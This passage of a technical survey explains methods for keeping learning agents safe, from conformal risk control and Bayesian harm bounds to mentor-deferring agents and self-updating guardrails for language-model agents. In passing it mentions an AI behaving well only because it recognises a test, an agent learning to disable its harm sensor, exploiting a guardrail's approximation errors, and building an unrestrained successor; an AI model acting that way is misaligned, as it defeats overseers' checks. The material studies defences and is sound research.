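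The second experiment added a feedback loop. A learner started with 48 examples from a typical region of a dataset and requested ten more, favouring those it was most uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues had marked many of the unusual examples as infeasible, so this preference led the learner towards infeasible requests. On datasets about robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending, Conformal Policy Control kept the rate of infeasible requests at the 20% tolerance while the learner's predictions improved. In some cases, its predictions became more accurate than an unrestricted learner's.

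In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design and learned from their scores over 20 rounds. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for valid sequences when it ran without control, but with control the rate followed the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests on invalid proposals.

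The last two experiments are good evidence that the method can hold a declared rate while an agent changes its own data. But the tolerances were high, and infeasible choices had only minor consequences. Serious harms call for much lower tolerances, which need more data. Even if the records contain no harm, the imaginary record alone rules out a tolerance of 0.1% until the agent has about 1,000 records.

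### Actions that the safe policy rarely takes

If the safe policy never takes an action, β × safe(a) is zero for every β, so no compromise can include that action. A delivery robot whose safe policy never crosses the wooden bridge will never correct its false alarm about the bridge. The guarantee still holds because it covers only harm, not missed opportunities.

The situation is better if the safe policy takes the action occasionally. Suppose it takes B once in 1,000 times. Then 1,000 records have a 37% chance of containing no B. In that case, an ordinary reweighted average would estimate the risk of every mix of A and B at about 1%, so the new policy would look safe although its true risk is 10.5%. Conformal Policy Control has to allow for the possibility that the next action is a B and causes harm, so it limits B's share to about 4%, where the true risk is 1.8%. The next 1,000 actions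 would then include about 40 Bs, enough to start estimating B's real harm rate. Occasional tries can therefore lead to useful evidence over a few rounds, even if the agent began with a false alarm about B.

The method also needs a starting policy whose true risk is within the tolerance. The agent can partly check this, since that policy's records have to pass the test at the smallest β. If they fail, the agent has no safer policy to use.

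The world must also stay the same apart from the agent's own choices. If ice makes B twice as dangerous, the old records understate B's risk, and reweighting can't correct this because the policies' probabilities contain no information about ice. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such changes and recalibrating after them.

Finally, the guarantee covers average risk. The average is over situations, so a policy can pass even if it is dangerous in a few of them. The average is also over the calibration records that the agent might have collected, so an unlucky operator can end up with a policy whose risk is well above the tolerance. In the example with 1,000 records, about 46% of operators would deploy a policy whose true risk exceeds 5%, usually by a little.

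### A guarantee for the policy actually chosen

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) address this last problem in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They want the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds the tolerance to be at most δ, which the operator sets, so they add a margin to the risk estimates.

1. The program estimates the risk of every candidate policy from the weighted records.
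2. It simulates the effect of luck by multiplying each record's contribution to the error by a random number that averages zero. It notes the largest resulting error among all candidates, and repeats this many times.
3. It sets the margin at the value that the largest error exceeds in only a fraction δ of the simulations.
4. The agent may use any candidate whose estimate plus the margin is within the tolerance. If there is none, it uses the safe policy.

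Like SafeOpt's bounds, the margin covers all candidates at once, so the agent can pick any that passes. But because they share one margin, a very bold candidate can widen it and make the agent more cautious about the rest. In the A/B example with δ = 10%, if the boldest candidate takes B a quarter of the time, the margin is roughly 1.4 percentage points and the agent can raise B's share to about 13%. Adding the policy that takes B half the time raises the margin to about 2.7 points, and then no candidate passes.

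Guo and colleagues also compute the weights more carefully. Their program builds a table with a row for each policy and a column for each record. Each cell holds the probability that the policy would take the recorded action. The program rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1, and the last row then gives the weights for the candidate policy. This is still an approximation, but it accounts for all the past policies without listing every order of the records.

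In one test, a policy for diagnosing breast cancer started with 50 records and gained 20 in each round. It was supposed to miss at most 4% of cancers, with δ = 10%. Two other tests involved choosing investments and answering safety questions. The new method had the lowest risk in all three tests, and over hundreds of runs it met the tolerance at least as often as intended. In a separate test on medical claims, the earlier search controlled only the average share of false claims, as its theory predicts. An older method with a high-probability guarantee met the target but discarded many more true claims.

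Only the tests on cancer and investments included a feedback loop. The test on safety questions used a fixed series of models, and the medical test had no policy updates. The new guarantee is also asymptotic, so the failure rate is certain to fall to δ only as the number of rounds grows without limit. The theorem for Conformal Policy Control applies to finite data, so an operator who switches to the new method loses a guarantee that covers the first few rounds. The new method still needs a safe fallback policy, situations drawn from an unchanging distribution, and a positive probability for every action.

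### People who react to the robot

The assumption that the world stays the same often fails when people are nearby. If a car starts driving closer to pedestrians, they step aside, so its old recordings no longer describe how they walk. Reweighting those recordings doesn't solve this, because the pedestrians in them were responding to the car's old behaviour.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let the car update its plan in episodes. It starts with a safety distance large enough to be valid, drives many times with the same plan, and measures how far people stray from their predicted paths. The next safety distance is

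distance from the new recordings + c × change in the plan,

where c is a cap on how strongly people's paths can respond to a change in the car's controls. The second term covers the worst reaction to a plan that nobody has seen yet. This creates a circular problem, since the new plan depends on the safety distance and the distance depends on how much the plan changes. If a number κ below 1 limits how strongly this circle feeds back on itself, the next distance when the recordings suggest a smaller one is

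(recorded distance + κ × old distance)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the starting distance was 8 metres and the first recordings suggested 1.31 metres. With κ set to 0.6, the formula gave 3.82 metres. After five updates, the distance had fallen to about 1 metre, and the aircraft could fly a straighter route.

A simulation with a car and a pedestrian shows why the extra term matters. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the safety distance 90% of the time. The full method met this target in every episode and settled at about 0.78 metres. When the car recalibrated after each episode without the extra term, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered once the plan had nearly stopped changing. Frequent recalibration is not enough while the agent is making large changes, because the latest data come from people's reactions to the previous plan.

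The quadcopter test is weaker evidence for the extra term. No aircraft collided under any method, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other five having learned to avoid collisions. The proof that the distance settles also requires κ below one third, so it does not cover this test, although the distance did settle.

The guarantee depends on the cap c. Engineers can estimate c from data, but a pedestrian who panics when the car gets unusually close may react more strongly than engineers would predict from any recording. Like the cap on steepness in safe Bayesian optimisation, c has to hold in situations the agent hasn't yet tried.

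### A budget for unsafe trials

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumptions about the harm function. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, allows up to a chosen fraction of trials to be unsafe, whereas SafeOpt aims for none. SAFE-BOCP guarantees that unsafe trials stay within that fraction even if the Gaussian process is completely wrong.

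The program keeps a running score of its failures. After each trial, it adds

η × (e − a),

where e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, a is slightly below the permitted fraction, and η sets how strongly the program reacts. A higher score leads to a wider safety margin around the model's estimates. At a score of 1 or more, the margin is infinite and the agent may only try settings that its designers already know to be safe.

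Suppose the agent has 100 trials, at most 10 may be unsafe, η is 2 and the score starts at 0. Zhang and colleagues' formula then sets a to about 0.086. One unsafe trial raises the score to 1.83, and the agent must use known safe settings for the next five trials before it may explore again. The model's quality affects how well the agent uses its other trials, but these forced returns to safe settings keep the number of unsafe trials from exceeding 10.

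In a simulation with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's share of unsafe trials stayed above 30% for much of the run, although its target was zero. SAFE-BOCP kept to its limit of 30% throughout and found slightly better settings. Zhang and colleagues also tested both methods on film recommendations, where a recommendation was unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt again missed its target of zero, while SAFE-BOCP kept to each limit tested. If the safety readings are noisy, another version of SAFE-BOCP counts borderline results as unsafe, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

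This guarantee holds because the agent reacts to harm that has already happened, so it does not show that the harm model is right about any particular setting. It counts every unsafe trial equally, whether the result is a disappointing film or a wrecked machine. It also requires that the agent can return to a safe setting after a failure, which a crashed drone may be unable to do.

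## Agents that assume the worst or ask for help when harm cannot be undone

Most guarantees for learning agents, like a budget for unsafe trials, assume that the agent can carry on after a failure. Researchers usually prove a limit on regret, the gap between the reward an agent earned and the reward a good policy would have earned. If the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, they count the agent as successful, even though it may keep making mistakes. Suppose a robot makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. If each mistake has a 5% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving all of them is about 0.6%.

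Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It can't learn by trial and error because its first choice is permanent. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with policies that start from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since no action there would earn more. Others require the agent to eventually find the best policy in any environment. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that such an agent must at some point try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

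The agent therefore needs information that its own trials can't safely provide. In one design, it keeps many theories of the world and acts as if the worst plausible one were true. In another, it asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations.

### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. If the committee always adopted the highest estimate of harm, one member with an absurd theory could block every action. So the guardrail also accounts for how plausible each theory is.

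Safety tests before release are only spot checks, as Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, and an AI system might behave well in them because it recognises a test. The paper's guardrail evaluates every action the agent proposes. For each action, it measures the plausibility of a theory by its posterior, the probability of the theory given the data, which is proportional to the theory's prior probability times the probability it gave to the observations.

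The simpler of the two bounds is for independent data, where every observation comes from the same unchanging distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts for the action. It then picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. Suppose theory A has a posterior of 90% and predicts harm with probability 2%, while theory B has a posterior of 10% and predicts 30%. The products are 0.018 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses B's 30%.

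With enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior if its prior was above zero. Any other theory can then have a larger product of posterior and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm than the true one. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent that picks its own actions does not collect independent data.

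### Why self-chosen data need not break the bound

The second bound allows any dependence between observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005.

Suppose the designers of a delivery robot consider two theories about a bridge. In the first, the bridge is sound and the robot falls in 1% of crossings. In the second, the bridge is rotten and the robot falls in 30%. The second theory is true, but the designers give it a prior of only 1%. The table shows how one crossing changes that theory's posterior.

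| Result of the crossing | True chance | New posterior of the true theory | 1 / posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 30% | 23.3% | 4.3 |
| No fall | 70% | 0.71% | 141 |

Before the crossing, 1/posterior was 100. Afterwards, its average is 0.3 × 4.3 + 0.7 × 141, which is again 100. If the robot instead takes a route the theories agree about, 1/posterior stays at 100. The robot's choice of route therefore can't raise 1/posterior on average, even if it bases that choice on earlier results.

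For the posterior to fall below 0.0005, its reciprocal would have to rise above 2,000, twenty times its starting value. A positive quantity whose average never rises has at most a one in twenty chance of ever growing that much. In this example, it would take nine safe crossings in a row from the start, which has a 4% chance of happening on a rotten bridge. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the same argument and note that it holds for every policy.

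The guardrail can therefore use a cutoff α just below δ times the prior of the true theory. It considers every theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones, which includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. The highest probability of harm among these theories is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every action at every moment, so like SafeOpt's bounds, it holds whichever actions the agent chooses.

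The cautious set can also protect the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when a sensor records harm. The two make the same predictions while the sensor works, so the data can't distinguish them. An agent that relied only on the second theory might learn to disable the sensor. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough cutoff, both theories probably remain in the set until the sensor first records harm incorrectly. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper with the sensor.

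### What the caution costs

Up to 2,000 theories can have a posterior of 0.0005 or more at the same time, and any one of them is enough to block an action. The designers also don't know which theory is true, so they have to set the cutoff low enough for the bound to hold for the least probable theory they want to cover. If that theory has a prior of 0.001, the cutoff drops to 0.00005.

Now suppose the bridge is sound. The theory that it is rotten still starts at 1%, so a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.0005 and a harm limit of 10% blocks every crossing. Nine safe crossings would remove the theory from the set, but the agent can't make them, so the false alarm persists. A person could correct it by crossing nine times, with a 91% chance of no falls. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit such overcaution, but leave this as an open problem.

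An experiment tested the bounds on a bandit that can explode. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds. Each option's average reward depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were 1,024 equally probable theories. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes for each harm limit. Two used the bounds. A third used the average probability of harm across all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The fourth used the true theory, which an agent would not normally know.

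With a very low cutoff, the guardrail for dependent data blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high cutoff, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. In between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes with more reward and sometimes with more explosions. With high cutoffs, it usually underestimated the risk of an option whose true risk was 50%. For 95% confidence here, the theory requires a cutoff below about 0.00005, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious. The experiment therefore supports the bound, but it doesn't show that the bound is more useful than a simple average.

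When the harm limit was 10% per action, the agent with the cheating guardrail also died often, even though the guardrail had a perfect estimate of each action's risk. If every action carried a 10% risk, 93% of 25-round episodes would end in an explosion.

### When the truth is not among the theories

Both bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs may never settle. An example from Bengio and colleagues can be adapted to an alley where the robot falls in half of its crossings. Suppose the robot considers only two theories, with fall rates of 40% and 60%. Chance runs of falls or safe crossings keep shifting the evidence from one theory to the other, so each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

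If safe crossings ever outnumber falls by 19, the posterior of the 60% theory drops below 0.0005. The guardrail then takes 40% as the worst case, although the true risk is 50%. A gap of that size is not unusual, since the typical gap after 400 crossings is about 20. More data doesn't fix this, just as it can't fix a wrong kernel in SafeOpt.

Designers can reduce the problem by including many more theories, but this makes the posterior harder to compute. In the bandit experiment, a program could list all 1,024 theories. A complete theory of a hospital or a city would be far too large, and the guardrail would have to search for the most alarming plausible one every time the agent proposed an action. Someone would also have to turn an instruction in ordinary language, such as "don't hurt anyone", into an event with a probability. Bengio hopes that neural networks can learn to approximate these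 calculations. Their estimates could then approach the true posterior as computing power grows, so more powerful systems might also be safer. But the bounds don't cover errors in the approximation, and the agent might learn to exploit those errors.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, extend the idea with a predictor that learns only from a fixed dataset, so neither its outputs nor their consequences affect its training. A harm model trained this way cannot influence the data it learns from. They mainly aim to prevent the predictor from developing goals of its own, and they argue that training would then rarely produce a predictor that dangerously underestimates harm. However, they define safety relative to the posterior, which can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. Their argument does not cover harm from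 honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter make a reward-seeking agent pessimistic. The agent adds theories in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a fraction β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those theories. The worst case of an unfamiliar action is usually bad, so such an agent would hardly explore. The agent therefore lets a mentor act in its place under either of two conditions.

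- The agent draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor's policy at random, according to their posteriors. It estimates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin.
- The worst-case reward is zero whatever the agent does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event before the mentor does. Such an agent will therefore probably avoid any catastrophe the mentor would not cause, even if the designers did not foresee or describe it and the mentor does not recognise the danger.

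The proof uses an alarming copy of the true theory.

1. Take any event that has not happened yet. The copy makes the same predictions as the true theory until the event happens, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.
2. All data so far fit both theories equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes.
3. The posterior of the true theory probably never falls far below its prior, so the copy's doesn't either.
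4. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the theories the agent considers. Any action that triggers the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another action or defers.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's prior and β is the share of the agent's posterior covered by the theories it considers. If w is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires those theories to cover 99.995% of the posterior.

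The agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half of the time, because neither choice is new. But it doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones. If nobody has ever crossed the wooden bridge, the first crossing is also unprecedented, so the robot leaves it to the mentor.

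This agent is a mathematical ideal. To make the result general, Cohen and Hutter include every theory that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. The agent would have to update the probability of each theory and plan against the worst of them, which is feasible only for very simple sets of theories. The performance results are purely asymptotic, so they don't show how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

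Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the design and prove a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent's theories also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent used to rewards near 1 could therefore lose much more from a novel scheme than it could gain. The mentor takes over whenever the best expected reward is −1 or less. With L = 99, this happens whenever the agent assigns at least a 2% probability to getting −99 from then on, because even with the maximum reward otherwise, its expected reward would be at most 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1.

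The mentor also takes over at random times, so the agent can learn strategies it wouldn't have tried. The chance that such a turn begins at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. The share of such steps therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows.

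The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, so complicated catastrophes need an enormous L. With a larger L, the mentor may also have to cause a harmless event many times before the agent will cause it on its own. This agent isn't computable either. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

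### An agent that asks too rarely

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities and doesn't use theories of the world. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

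Those answers are useful only if they apply to other situations too. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. (This L is a cap on steepness, as in safe Bayesian optimisation, and has nothing to do with the large negative reward above.)

They first prove that this is not enough. If the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its probability of catastrophe approaches 100% in some problems, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into many short sections. Each section has its own correct action, which gives no information about the correct action in the next section.

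Suppose there are 10,000 sections and one million rounds, L is 1, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the agent has to guess in them and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Because the sections are short, each wrong choice adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

### An agent that learns when to ask

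The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known class too simple to fit every possible pattern of answers. For example, the policy might call slopes safe below some angle and dangerous above it, so one answer about a slope also settles many others. Plaut and colleagues measure this simplicity by standard dimensions from learning theory, and for some classes they also require that the situations not be too concentrated on particular points.

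For two possible actions, their algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, which reflects how well that policy has matched the mentor's answers.
2. In a random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
3. In other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that policy proposes.
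4. It looks for the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each one can raise the risk of catastrophe. If L is 1 and the agent makes 50 mistakes, each within a distance of 0.001 of a suitable recorded case, together they raise that risk by at most 5 percentage points.

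Plaut and colleagues prove that as the planned number of rounds T grows, both the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help fall towards zero. If one number describes each situation, the bound on the risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3) and the share of rounds with a question as T^(−1/6). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 1% and 10% for a million rounds. With ten numbers per situation, the figures are 52% and 72%, because the agent needs far more examples before every new case resembles one it has seen. The added risk is measured relative to the mentor's, so an agent with a reckless mentor may end up just as reckless.

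This first result covers only catastrophe, not reward. It also compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, whereas a real agent's actions affect which situations it reaches. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to environments with irreversible changes. Their measure compares the reward the agent earns along its own path with the reward the mentor would have earned from the same start. An agent in Hell therefore scores badly if the mentor would have reached Heaven.

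In the extension, any move towards states that the mentor would have been less likely to reach counts as a kind of catastrophe. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the agent can lose at most T in reward over T steps from a lasting wrong turn, so its expected loss is at most about T times the total risk of a wrong turn. That risk falls towards zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too. The agent also asks for help less and less often. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so that an agent could in principle ask about every one. This guarantee also covers agents that never see exactly the same state twice.

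Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Even with the new proof's better rates, halving how often the agent asks questions takes about four million times as many rounds if ten numbers describe each state. They suggest starting the agent with existing records, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation.

### When the agent misjudges what is familiar

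The agent's measure of distance determines when it asks for help, and therefore what it learns. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need the correct distance to the nearest relevant case. Plaut and colleagues discuss an agent that reads X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as similar. As they point out, a better measure would place the two spots far apart, but someone still has to find that measure. They concede that their method relies on perfect distances, which is similar to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building such a detector is a major open problem.

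The similarity assumption can't simply be dropped. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is learnable in the ordinary sense.

Some errors in the measure are more serious than others. If it exaggerates distances, the agent asks more questions than necessary. If it makes all distances ten times too small, the guarantee still holds with an L ten times as large. This makes the bound on the risk ten times weaker, but the bound still falls towards zero over longer runs.

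Leaving a feature out of the measure is much worse. Suppose the robot's measure includes the steepness and surface of a route but not ice. The mentor once led it down the cobbled alley on a dry day. On an icy day, the measured distance to that case is zero, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Say it makes 20 mistakes in total. With a correct measure, each might add at most 0.1% to the risk, or 2% altogether. If five of those mistakes happen on ice and each has a 20% chance of destroying the robot, it has only a 33% chance of surviving all five.

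An agent that asks for help has the opposite problem from one that avoids predicted harm. The mentor's answer corrects the agent when it wrongly treats a situation as unfamiliar, but when it wrongly treats one as familiar, it doesn't ask and so gets no answer that could reveal the danger.

The random questions in step 2 provide some protection because they don't depend on the distance measure. If each situation is described by one number and the agent runs for a million rounds, it asks at random in 10% of rounds, which leaves a 59% chance that it asks no random question during five icy crossings. An answer changes the weights of the candidate policies but not the distance measure, and it helps only if some of those policies can take ice into account. Engineers could also use the random questions to test the measure, by looking for cases where the mentor acted differently in two situations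 that the agent considered almost identical, though rare dangers would produce few such cases.

A pessimistic agent would make the same mistake if none of its theories included the effect of ice. Cohen and Hutter reduce that risk by including an enormous range of theories, but this also makes their agent impossible to run. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need far less computation to decide whether to ask for help, but only because the distance measure already determines which differences matter.

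## Guardrails of language-model agents that learn from deployment

A guardrail checks the actions an agent proposes before the agent carries them out. Unlike asking a mentor for help, this doesn't rely on the agent noticing that it needs help. Language-model agents can now read private files, send messages and run long tasks with software tools, so a guardrail may be the last check before a real mistake.

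The guardrail is often itself a language model. It takes in the task, the history and the proposed action, and outputs "allow" or "refuse". It learns a general model of harm in training, but which actions are acceptable depends on where it is deployed. A hospital and a marketing firm have different rules about what an assistant may tell a client, and nobody can write down all of these rules in advance. Developers therefore want guardrails to learn from their mistakes after deployment.

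### What a blocked action leaves behind

Suppose an assistant at an insurance office is about to send a client's claim history to an employee who needs it. If the guardrail wrongly allows this, the client may find out and complain. If it wrongly blocks the message, nobody can observe that sending it would have been harmless. The only evidence of the mistake would be a complaint from the employee, and a busy employee may do without the file instead of complaining.

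A complaint is also weaker evidence than an outcome, because it records only the employee's opinion that the message was harmless. But a person can often judge a blocked message by reading it, which is an advantage over the case of the delivery robot and the wooden bridge. Missed harms can stay hidden too, since the client may never hear about the leak.

Uneven reporting can mislead the operator. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 100 messages in a month and wrongly allows 10, and people report 5% of the wrongly blocked messages and 80% of the wrongly allowed ones. The operator then receives five complaints about blocked messages and eight about allowed ones. The guardrail seems slightly too permissive, although it wrongly blocked ten times as many messages as it wrongly allowed.

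### Rules drawn from user reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns from such reports by building up a memory of written rules, while the underlying model stays fixed.

1. During the day, the guardrail decides on each action with the help of the rules it has.
2. Users report mistakes, along with the answer they think was right.
3. At the end of the day, a larger language model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules. One such rule said that people in confidential roles may share general or public information.
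4. A program merges rules that mean nearly the same thing. For each rule, it counts the reports that confirm it and those that contradict it.
5. The next day, the guardrail sees the broad rules that resemble the case at hand and have enough evidence behind them. If no rule applies, it decides as it did before.

A broad rule can be too coarse. If it covers 20% of all cases and the right answer is "refuse" in 30% of those, giving the same answer every time is wrong in at least 6% of all cases. LiSA therefore looks for groups of similar cases with conflicting reports and writes a narrow local rule for each side. One group was about telling others that a friend had attended a public lecture. According to the reports, this was acceptable when the event was an interfaith dialogue but not when a fringe group had held it, and the local rules describe that difference.

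The guardrail receives relevant local rules and their counts, even when a rule has little evidence. Kim and colleagues reason that requiring a minimum amount of evidence would suppress the warnings that matter most near a boundary.

### How much evidence a broad rule needs

A rule that one report has confirmed has a perfect record, and so does a rule that twenty reports have confirmed. To tell them apart, LiSA treats a rule's reliability as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at first. After s confirmations and c contradictions, the probability distribution for the reliability is Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The rule's score is the value that its reliability exceeds with 95% probability. If there are no contradictions, the score is

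0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

The guardrail uses a broad rule only if the score is at least 0.55.

| Confirmations | Contradictions | Share confirmed | Score | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.87 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

If the reports are independent and typical of future cases, a rule that passes has at most a 5% chance of being right less than 55% of the time. This guarantee covers individual rules, not the guardrail's final decisions, because the language model may misapply a good rule.

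Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether it is appropriate to share information, and AgentHarm covers harmful behavior by agents. The simulated deployments lasted five or ten days, with 50 or 60 cases a day. After each day, they tested the guardrail on cases it never learned from. LiSA scored highest on all three benchmarks with both of the small language models used as guardrails.

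The table shows final macro-F1 scores for one of these models, averaged over the benchmarks. Macro-F1 combines how well the guardrail recognises actions to allow with how well it recognises actions to refuse, and a perfect score is 1. For two of the columns, the researchers randomly flipped some of the reported answers.

| Guardrail | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
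| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Checklist that grows with experience | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Memory of similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

A wrong report affects many later decisions when it shapes a broad rule, so the guardrail that relied on broad rules alone lost more than half its improvement when 20% of the reports were wrong. The evidence requirement reduced this problem. At the same error rate, LiSA scored 0.854 when it used every rule regardless of evidence, 0.883 when it judged rules by the share of reports that confirmed them, and 0.917 when it used the lower bound. When all reports were correct, the bound made almost no difference to the average score, and the local rules mattered more.

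### Can an unused rule earn its way into use?

The evidence requirement could keep some rules from ever being used, since a rule that the guardrail never uses can't accumulate evidence. Kim and colleagues don't test this directly, so what follows is an inference from how their program works.

An unused rule stays in memory and can still gain confirmations. If the guardrail repeats the mistake and someone reports it, the larger model may write a similar rule, which the program merges with the old one. The unused rule can therefore still come into use, unlike an option that a bandit learner has abandoned, but its evidence comes from repeated mistakes. If a rule needs five relevant reports and people report mistakes at the rates in the insurance example, a rule against a type of leak would come into use after about six leaks, while a rule that permits a harmless type of message would need about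 100 wrong blocks. If nobody reports the wrong blocks, the guardrail will keep blocking those messages.

A rule in use has a different problem, because the guardrail in the simulation receives feedback only about its mistakes. The rule therefore seems to gain a contradiction when it leads to a wrong decision but no confirmation when it leads to a correct one. If a rule entered use with five confirmations and was right in 95 of its next 100 cases, the five contradictions would lower its score to 0.27 and the guardrail would stop using it. The mistakes that the rule had prevented would then return and produce new confirmations.

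The counts can also overstate the evidence. The program scores each new rule against all of that day's reports and counts any report with the same recommended answer as a confirmation, even if the report was about something else. If nine reports arrive and all say that the guardrail should have allowed the action, every new rule that recommends "allow" starts with a score of 0.74 and can be used the next morning. If two similar rules from that day merge, the program adds their counts, so each report counts twice.

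Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their reliability guarantee doesn't account for how earlier choices of rules affect later evidence. They expect rebuilding the rules daily to help only partly.

### Simulated reports and real ones

By the end of the day, the simulated users had reported every action the guardrail wrongly allowed or wrongly blocked, whereas real feedback is one-sided. The results are good evidence that LiSA can learn from a few reports, some of them wrong, but they don't show how it would perform if most wrong blocks went unreported.

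The errors in the reports were also independent. With 20% of answers flipped, the chance that five reports are all wrong is about 1 in 3,000. But if five employees misunderstand a privacy policy in the same way, their reports may all be wrong, and the bound would still count them as five separate pieces of evidence. Kim and colleagues note that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong.

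An operator could measure the gap by having reviewers check a random sample of allowed and blocked actions. If they checked one in 50 blocked messages, each wrong block they found would represent about 50, which is also a form of importance weighting. The reviewers would find some wrong blocks even if no employee complained.

### Why a guard's verdicts are not outcomes

A guardrail that learned from its own verdicts would count each block as a harm prevented. If it blocked the same type of harmless message 20 times, a rule against such messages would reach a score of 0.87 with no evidence that they were harmful.

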